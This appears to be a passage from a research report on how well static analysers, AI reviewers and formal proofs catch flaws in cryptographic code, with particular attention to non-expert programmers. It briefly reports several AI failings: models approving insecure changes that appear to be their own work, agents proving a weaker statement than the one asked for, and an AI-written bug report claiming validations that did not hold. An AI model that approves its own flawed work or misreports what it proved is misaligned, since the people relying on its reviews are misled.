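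A scan of files would also miss the worst of the failures described here. Moltbook's problem was in its database settings, which may not appear in any published file. The code in the server with the shared identity and in the library with the missing check looked ordinary but did too little.

The flaw rate in AI-attributed files does not show that AI makes code less secure unless it is compared with the rate in similar human-written files, measured in the same way. Suppose that 15% of Python files and 5% of other files have a detectable flaw, whoever wrote them. If 70% of the AI-attributed files are in Python, 12% of them will have a flaw. If only 30% of the human-written files are in Python, their rate will be 8%. The AI-attributed files would then have a flaw rate 50% higher, even though the two groups' code was equally secure in every language. Differences in the length, age and purpose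 of the files can distort the comparison in the same way.

The fairest comparison would be between AI-written and human-written changes within the same project that did similar jobs at about the same time. It would still measure only the flaws that a scanner can recognise.

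## Whether analysis tools and AI reviewers find the flaws

Static analysers and AI reviewers find real flaws in security code, including some that specialists had missed. But these tools also miss flaws and raise false alarms, and often only an expert can recognise either error. People who cannot judge the code therefore get less from the tools than experts do.

### How an analyser recognises a fixed nonce

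Rust programmers often create a random nonce in two steps:

```rust
let mut bytes = [0u8; 12];              // twelve zero bytes
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut bytes);           // replaced with random bytes
let nonce = Nonce::from_slice(&bytes);
```

Without the second line, the nonce would stay at zero for every message. A simple text search finds the same twelve zeros in both versions. To tell them apart, an analyser has to trace the nonce variable from the encryption call back to where the program created it, and check whether a secure random generator filled it in between.

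CodeQL turns a program into a database of facts about how its parts connect, then runs queries on that database. Elsayed and colleagues ran 38 of its security queries on the 56 AI-written Rust programs that compiled. The queries raised only two alarms, both the false ones mentioned earlier, about a buffer like the one above. CodeQL missed both known critical flaws, which were the reused nonce and the key written into the source code.

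Elsayed and colleagues blame CodeQL's inability to follow a value from one statement to the next. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) describes CodeQL doing this in another language, so that explanation is probably too general. The Rust query may not have treated filling a buffer as replacing its contents.

The researchers' own checker traces the buffer, so it found that the program reused a nonce by passing the same variable to two encryption calls without generating new random bytes in between. A search for constants would have missed the reuse because the nonce was random the first time.

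This checker flagged 57% of the programs, but most of those had only the crash problem described earlier, so the figure exaggerates its advantage over CodeQL. The researchers also wrote the rules for mistakes they expected to find. An earlier version missed the hard-coded key because it appeared as text instead of a list of numbers, and they then extended the rule to catch it. The comparison omits any flaw that neither tool has a rule for.

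Elsayed and colleagues tested the checker on 18 known misuses translated from a Java benchmark, and it found 14. It missed keys and nonces that reached the encryption call indirectly, for example through a second variable. It raised no false alarms on the benchmark's two sound programs, but two programs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

Judging by the published rules, the checker could also miss a counter that resets to zero when the program restarts, if the encryption call is in its own function. But it would flag a safe loop that uses a properly stored counter, because the loop contains no random generator. The checker does not examine what happens when the program restarts, which is where the two counters differ.

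### Where the tools disagree

Andersson and Monperrus ran four analysers on 328 open-source projects written in Go, a language common in server software. All four tools flagged only 1.3% of the lines that at least one flagged. This is partly because the tools check for different kinds of misuse. Of the 14 kinds the researchers listed, each tool covers between 4 and 13. But even for faulty settings on secure connections, which all four tools check, they agreed on only 80 of 1,391 lines (6%).

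The analyser Gosec reported 2,517 cases of predictable random numbers, and CodeQL reported 14. The counts differ because Gosec warns wherever a program calls an ordinary random generator, while CodeQL warns only if the output reaches a cryptographic function. Gosec will therefore flag many harmless programs, and CodeQL will miss a flaw if it fails to trace the output to that function.

A warning is more believable when several tools raise it, but it may still not matter. The researchers checked five connection warnings that all four tools raised, and all five were correct. Of five that only Gosec raised, three were false. Three of the tools agreed on five short keys, but four of those keys were in mock or example code that would probably never protect anything.

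Tools also miss familiar mistakes written in unfamiliar ways. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) studied how Android applications choose ciphers and check servers' certificates. They tested popular detectors on 23 basic patterns from those applications. No tool could interpret 12 of the patterns, which accounted for about 12,800 of the 59,000 calls the test represented. In one known example, CryptoGuard recognises the outdated cipher DES when a programmer writes its name in capitals but not in lower case, though Java accepts both.

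Some security tasks have no suitable analysis tool. When Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard before their trial with professional developers, it failed to detect the relevant flaws in secure connections. They also found no automated tool for detecting OAuth misuse. Two people with security experience therefore reviewed every program against a fixed list, and they agreed almost perfectly. The list must have helped by telling them which safeguards should be there. A developer without such a list would have had no suitable tool and no clear idea of what to look for.

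### Language models as misuse detectors

A language model can recognise a misuse without a rule for every way of writing it. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with CryptoGuard on 171 short Java programs, using the F-score, which combines the share of real flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. GPT-3.5 averaged 86% across the types of misuse, and 94.6% after the researchers gave it detailed rules and examples. With these, it beat CryptoGuard on ten of twelve types.

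GPT-3.5's main weakness was flagging sound code that looks suspicious. In one program, the first line selects an outdated cipher, but a later line always replaces it before the program encrypts anything. On sound programs of this kind, GPT-3.5 raised a false alarm in 54 of 60 runs, or 19 of 60 with the detailed instructions. It also made arithmetic errors, in one answer treating 1,020 as less than 1,000.

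Masood and Martin (2024), in *Beyond Static Tools*, compared GPT-4o-mini with three analysers on two larger collections. They concluded that it surpassed the best of them on the first collection, CryptoAPI-Bench, though not on the second, from the security organisation OWASP. The last row of this table adds an imaginary tool that calls every program flawed:

| Tool | CryptoAPI-Bench: flaws found, of 144 | False alarms, of 37 sound programs | OWASP: flaws found, of 477 | False alarms, of 498 sound programs |
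|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |
| Flag everything | 144 | 37 | 477 | 498 |

On CryptoAPI-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had the highest F-score of the tools tested, 87.6%. A hypothetical tool that flagged every program as flawed would have scored 88.6%, because four-fifths of the programs in the benchmark are flawed.

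The same problem undermines a third test, in which Masood and Martin used 30 programs, all but one containing disguised misuses, to check whether the model could handle unusual code. GPT-4o-mini flagged all 30. Across the three collections, it classified only 3 of the 1,186 programs as safe, and all 3 were flawed. The researchers think it misclassified general recommendations as misuses. They also argue, reasonably, that missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm, but warnings don't help identify flawed programs if nearly every program gets one.

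GPT-4o did much better in 2026 as the judge in the CIPHER benchmark, where it worked from a list of flaw types. Its false alarm and miss rates were each roughly one in seven. These are the most relevant estimates for AI-written cryptographic code, although the audited sample was small and the model is now old.

### AI auditors on real libraries

Recent AI auditors have found flaws that would be hard to write a rule for. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. The most serious was in a method of encryption that lets a sender specify who may read a message, such as finance workers in the United States. The library divided a secret incorrectly, so anyone with a key from the system could read every message. A test that only checked whether the intended readers could decrypt their messages would have passed.

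General-purpose models with instructions from zkSecurity's experts found the first six bugs in the library. The company's own AI auditor then found the seventh and most serious, so finding six bugs had not shown that the library was nearly free of them.

zkSecurity scanned more than 200 projects and collected over a thousand possible bugs. Chaliasos and Pham list three reports from this work, covering twelve confirmed bugs in total. These numbers don't measure accuracy, because the firm's experts have to check each candidate by hand, which they say is now the main bottleneck. The firm has not published how many candidates turned out to be false.

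Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Chai*, measured misses directly. They had discovered two serious flaws in how wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, checks certificates. Either could lead a program to accept an impostor's certificate. They then asked two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to look for a flaw of this kind, with ten runs for each level of help:

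| Hint | Claude Code, first flaw | Claude Code, subtler flaw | Codex, either flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The file | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A recorded change to the code | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The wording of the request may partly explain why Claude Code almost never found the subtler flaw. It was asked whether the library contained a flaw, so it could reasonably stop after finding the first one. This explanation does not apply to Codex. Stronger models have come out since, but an earlier audit with Anthropic's powerful Mythos model also found neither flaw.

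Villa and colleagues found both flaws with a different method, differential testing. An AI agent proposes unusual certificates, and the system gives each one to 13 libraries that follow the same standard. If one library accepts a certificate that the others reject, at least one of them is probably wrong. The disagreement is evidence that does not depend on the model's opinion. A crash can often confirm a memory error, but a cryptographic mistake usually has no such visible sign. A person still has to decide what each disagreement means, and preparing a report for a library's maintainers took two to five hours.

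This method needs several programs that do the same job, so it suits widely used standards but not the clinic's encryption, which has no equivalents. Villa and colleagues also found that libraries often leave a safeguard to the application, whose programmers assume that the library provides it. For example, many libraries for a common sign-in system check that a login message is genuine but not whether someone has used it before. A reviewer who reads only the application could easily miss this, because each part looks correct by itself.

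### Reviewing their own code

Kahn and Hastings point out that a non-expert who writes code with a language model will probably also review it with one. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 programs that the models had written and in which a solver had found a fault. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge to identify these faults but don't apply it when writing code. However, the test contained no sound programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Most of the evidence also concerned general programming faults, not cryptography.

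*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they approved insecure changes more often when the changes appeared to be their own work, especially work from earlier in the same conversation. Asking for the review in a new conversation, or from a different model, would probably help, but it wouldn't supply missing knowledge. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot's follow-up review added the missing hostname check in 42% of cases, and in about a third it neither added nor recommended the check.

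No study here compares how the same model reviews its own cryptographic code and equally difficult code from elsewhere, using both sound and flawed programs. The bias is well enough supported to justify a separate reviewer, but its size for cryptographic code is unknown. A separate reviewer can also make the opposite error, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be faulty.

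### What a clean report means

How much a clean report should reassure someone depends on how common flaws are and how many of them the tool catches. Suppose that a share *p* of programs is flawed, and that the tool flags a share *d* of the flawed programs and a share *f* of the sound ones. The chance that a program with a clean report is flawed is then:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

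Suppose 40% of programs are flawed and the tool wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If it catches 85% of the flawed programs, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 40% to 10%. If it catches only 40% of them, the chance falls only to about 31%. If the tool cannot detect a kind of flaw at all, a clean report provides no reassurance about that flaw. CodeQL's clean reports on the Rust programs may have provided little or no reassurance for this reason.

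A non-expert rarely knows these numbers. The report may not even make clear whether the tool finished. One of the four Go analysers failed on 23% of the projects, and a failed run could produce the same empty list of warnings as a successful one. A clean report usually shows, at most, that the tool found none of the problems covered by its rules in the files it could read. It doesn't cover the clinic's own rules about who may see which record unless someone has configured the tool to check them.

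Rerunning an AI reviewer is of limited help. Claude Code found the subtler wolfSSL flaw in 1 of 30 runs. If that were its chance of success on each run, ten runs would all miss the flaw about 71% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 89 runs. At the study's average cost, 89 runs would come to around $360, which many companies could afford. But the user wouldn't know in advance how many runs a flaw required, and more runs won't help if the model can't detect the flaw at all.

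Using a different kind of tool is often more useful than running the same one again. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model that looked for bugs directly in eleven web applications found 1,824 that the researchers could reproduce. A second method, which works through a program's possible inputs mathematically, found 221, but the model had missed a third of those. These were ordinary bugs, but tools that work differently are also less likely to miss the same cryptographic flaws. All of them could still miss a requirement that nobody has stated.

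### What to do with a disputed warning

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a warning is right. *FP-Predictor* (2026) tested a program for recognising false alarms on 27 warnings that a benchmark listed as false. The program classified only one of them as false. The researchers inspected the other 26 and decided that the benchmark had mislabelled 22, which pointed to real misuse. Their decision also made their own program look much better, so an independent check would be useful. But if specialists can't easily settle such labels, a non-expert is unlikely to do so by reading the warning.

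zkSecurity's AI rated four of the seven CIRCL bugs as more severe than Cloudflare did, and one as less severe. Cloudflare's ratings partly reflected the effect on its own services, so another user of the library might need to take a "low" bug seriously.

The detail in a report can also mislead. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes an AI-written report to the Browser-use project that listed ten findings and claimed that several AI agents had reviewed them to reduce false alarms. One supposedly validated attack required an outsider to control a particular web address. The project replied that the address was fixed in the code, so the attack could not work.

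The same study describes a much better report to OpenSSL from someone who admitted they were not an expert on the type of processor involved. Claude had noticed that a check for missing keys did the opposite of what the comment beside it described. The maintainer confirmed the mistake, traced it to copied code and promised a test. The reporter did not need to understand the encryption, because the claim was narrow and anyone who could read the code could compare it with the comment.

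Non-experts can ask for this kind of evidence. If a tool warns the clinic's programmer about a fixed nonce, the programmer can ask for the test that encrypts the same note twice. If the test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, the warning was right.

Accepting every suggested repair is risky, even when it looks harmless. Generating a fresh nonce for each new message adds almost no overhead, and old notes stay readable as long as the program stored the nonce with each one. But changing how the program derives its key could make every existing note unreadable. If the programmer can neither test a warning nor undo the repair, someone with the relevant expertise needs to review them before patients' data is at stake.

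## What a machine-checked proof of security code guarantees

Formal verification can show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, which testing cannot do. Someone writes a specification, a person or an AI model proves that the code meets it, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. The best argument for letting machines replace an expert's reading is that the user does not have to trust the model or understand the proof. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states, and the specifications people usually use leave out much of what protects users.

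### From a test to a theorem

The round-trip test tries one of the clinic's notes at a time. The matching specification covers every key *k*, nonce *n* and message *m*:

decrypt(*k*, *n*, encrypt(*k*, *n*, *m*)) = *m*

A machine-checked proof is a chain of small steps. Each step must follow from the program's definition or from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic, and the checker rejects the proof if any step does not. Kleppmann points out that the checker is itself a verified program.

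This specification guarantees almost no security, though. The clinic's program satisfies it despite using a fixed nonce, and so would a program whose `encrypt` function returned the message unchanged.

A stronger specification is hard to write. Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, so proofs about cryptographic code usually establish functional correctness, meaning that the code computes exactly what a published standard prescribes. Cryptographers assess separately whether the standard is secure.

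### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

The largest project of this kind so far is the one Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026, which covered the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. For each test, they turned the outcome it looks for into a theorem. Claude wrote the proofs, and the established proof checker Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, they proved this property:

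*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program. The theorem assumes a program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. It also assumes that Linux behaves as the researchers modelled it. Within those limits, the theorem guarantees far more than a fuzz test could show, because a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ inputs of that size.

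Trying to prove the property also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving the property, so those proofs apply to the patched versions, and anyone running an old version still has the bug.

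Anthropic contrasts this speed with the 20 person-years that experts spent on the operating system core seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the length of that proof as 200,000 lines. Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, which nobody needs to read. But the comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved functional correctness, a much stronger property than not crashing. A fairer comparison would be with another result that OpenNET describes, Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to the published zlib standard.

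The no-crash property does not cover library functions that the test programs never call. OpenNET also lists multithreading, library code loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware as outside the proofs. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that security specialists produced with help from AI models about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

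For security code, the larger omission is that a program can exit normally and still be insecure. A program that encrypts with a fixed nonce can exit normally on every input, and so can a login page that accepts any password.

### Constant-time behaviour

A program can also return the right answer and reveal a secret through the time it takes. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) uses password comparison as an example. Suppose a function compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the guess is *maple* and the password is *tulip*, it stops after one comparison. If the password is *mango*, it stops after three. Both runs correctly reject the guess, and neither looks wrong by itself, but the difference in their timing reveals information about the password. The usual remedy is to compare every character each time.

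Code is constant-time if its running time reveals nothing about its secrets. A specification for this has to compare pairs of runs, which Anthropic's no-crash property does not do. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, start from the standard definition. They record a trace of every memory address the program uses and every branch it takes, since these are what normally affect its timing. The program is constant-time if, for any public input *p* and any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

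trace(*p*, *s*₁) = trace(*p*, *s*₂)

This definition fails when a program may legitimately behave differently on identical inputs, for example because the compiler can choose where to put temporary data. For such programs, the specification requires a rule that predicts the trace from the public inputs and any choices the compiler makes. The same rule must work for every secret. If the specification allowed a different rule for each passphrase, the rule could output the passphrase, and a program that leaked it would pass. In the formal notation, the two versions differ only in the order of two symbols, which a non-expert would be unlikely to notice.

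Compilers can turn constant-time source code into instructions that branch on a secret. Conoly and colleagues proved that their compiler preserves constant-time behaviour, and applied the proof to several core cryptographic routines. Most projects have no comparable proof. Bhargavan explains in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that the developers of libcrux, a Rust library, check the source code for operations such as branching on a secret or dividing one. This does not rule out leaks that the compiler introduces, but the work uncovered KyberSlash, a timing flaw in other implementations of the encryption method Kyber.

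Testing the compiled program is easier but gives weaker assurance. Njungle and colleagues built a tool that runs a function with different secrets and compares how many instructions of each type the function executes. The tool caught every leaky example they tried. But it tests only some of the possible secrets, and it would miss a leak that comes only from reading a different memory address for each secret, because the instruction counts would be the same.

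### Correct ciphers and careless callers

AI can now write proofs about cryptographic libraries that people use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which proved the functional correctness of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind many digital signatures and key exchanges. This took 11.4 hours and cost $467, compared with the five months of focused work by three people that the library's own developers reported. CryptoProver also verified a RustCrypto implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 that had no earlier proof. It did not change the running code of either library.

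Those figures overstate the saving in human work, because people supplied the contracts, which state what each public function must do. The developers' five months may have included writing similar contracts. The researchers also added safeguards beyond the proof checker, including eight checks on each result and an isolated environment where the model could not look up the existing proof. They did not prove constant-time behaviour.

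ChaCha20, like GCM, needs a nonce. A proof of functional correctness shows that the library returns the prescribed output for every key, nonce and message. If a program passes twelve zero bytes as the nonce for every message under the same key, the library still returns the prescribed output and the theorem still holds, but the messages lose their protection.

Uniqueness is a property of all the calls a program makes with the same key. For any two different calls *i* and *j*, it requires that

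nonce*ᵢ* ≠ nonce*ⱼ*

To prove that a program never repeats a nonce, someone has to model the whole program, including where it stores its counter and what happens after a restart. If the program uses random nonces, no one can prove this, because a repeat is possible, though very unlikely. The specification must instead limit the probability of a repeat and assume that the random generator works.

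### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen marketed its library libcrux as formally verified. In early 2026, Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, reported five flaws in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries and criticised how the company had handled a sixth from 2025. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.

| Flaw | Where it was |
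|---|---|
| Wrong results on some ARM processors | Unproved substitute for a processor instruction |
| Nonces repeat after about 4.3 billion messages | hpke-rs, a separate library that calls the ciphers |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | hpke-rs |
| Key generation loses 5 of 256 bits of randomness | Unproved wrapper around proved code |
| A damaged message crashes the program | Unproved wrapper around a proved cipher |
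| A valid signature can be turned into a second valid one | Signature code, which lacked an extra rule |

The first five flaws were outside the proved ciphers. In the crash, for example, the cipher correctly reported an error, but the wrapper mishandled it. The signature flaw is harder to classify, because Bitcoin requires the extra rule but a proof against a specification without it would succeed.

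The library hpke-rs could repeat a nonce, which is the caller's mistake described in the previous section. No proof about the cipher could have prevented this. The library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and derived each nonce from the number. In finished programs, the counter returned to zero after 2³² messages without raising an error, so the nonces began to repeat. A program sending 1,000 messages a second under one key would take about 50 days to reach that point, so few users were likely to be affected.

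In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that only parts of libcrux were verified and that its documentation recorded which ones. He acknowledged two of the six flaws, both in unverified code, and said nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also described nine years' experience with HACL\*, an older verified library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, just over 1% of the total. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the connecting code. This is good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover.

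The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the proofs for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. In two of them, the specification was wrong but the code was correct. ML-KEM compresses numbers and later restores them approximately. A compressed 0 should come back as 0, but at one compression setting the specification turned it into 832. At the setting that compresses least, the specification differs from the standard on about 31% of inputs, so Symbolic Software slightly exaggerates when it says the two disagree on every input at all five settings.

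The third error was a false claim, inside a proof, that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 all fit into a single bit. A proof checker would normally reject this, but the project's default settings made it accept that part without checking. Symbolic Software found no automated build that enabled the check, although the project's status page listed the part as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again.

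None of these three errors made the running code wrong, so Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still holds in a narrow sense. But those parts of the code had not actually been verified, because nobody had run the checker on them. Running it would probably have revealed the wrong specifications, since the correct code could not have matched them.

Symbolic Software (2026) later reported three errors in libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a signature standard. One was another wrong specification, and the other two were in executable code, including a signature check that could never reject anything. Cryspen fixed both code flaws in March. It had claimed to verify many, but not all, of the core ML-DSA modules, so these flaws alone do not show that a proof failed.

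The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Symbolic Software's founder had acted disproportionately and not in good faith. The most important complaint for users came from a reader quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, who could not tell whether their version contained the fixes because Cryspen had not published an advisory.

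### Who writes the specification

If a model writes both the specification and the proof, the checker cannot detect whether the specification differs from what the user wanted. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The researchers supplied the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false claim became provable. A theorem about the clinic's encryption could be just as meaningless if it assumed something impossible about the keys.

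Estimates of how often AI-written formal specifications match their intended meaning vary. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. A study summarised by ScienceToStartup found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a program verification benchmark, though only 81.3% passed the benchmark's own scoring. A non-expert's request for a secure patient database lacks the clear description of what the program should do that benchmark problems include.

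Standard specifications written by experts would avoid some of this. Every implementation of ML-KEM has to compute the same function, so one specification can serve them all. Experts make mistakes too. Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote the two faulty ML-KEM specifications, which went uncorrected for 18 months. But many people have a reason to check a shared specification, and they can run it on examples with known answers. One example with a compressed zero would have revealed the wrong formula.

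Someone also has to check that the proof is about the agreed specification, because an agent that cannot prove a statement may prove a weaker one instead. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes VibeRegistry, a registry in which human experts approve the specifications and software confirms that each proof establishes exactly the approved statement. The registry had only a few entries in April 2026, but its creator hopes to add AI-written software libraries.

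The most useful specification for the clinic's encryption might be one that the clinic's programmer never sees. Experts could verify a library that accepts a key and a message and generates the nonce itself, with a proven limit on the chance that a nonce repeats. The programmer could then not mishandle the nonce, but would still need to protect the key. Login standards such as OAuth could work similarly. People at Galois hope that non-experts will be able to use formal verification, and this seems realistic for requirements like these that many programs share.

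The clinic's access rules still have to come from its staff. They can judge a rule such as "patients may read only their own records", and they may notice that it leaves out parents who need to see a child's file. They probably cannot tell whether the formal version means the same thing. An assistant could help by asking about particular cases, such as whether a nurse from another ward may open a given file, and comparing the staff's answers with what the formal rule allows. This would catch some mistakes, but only in the cases somebody thought to ask about.
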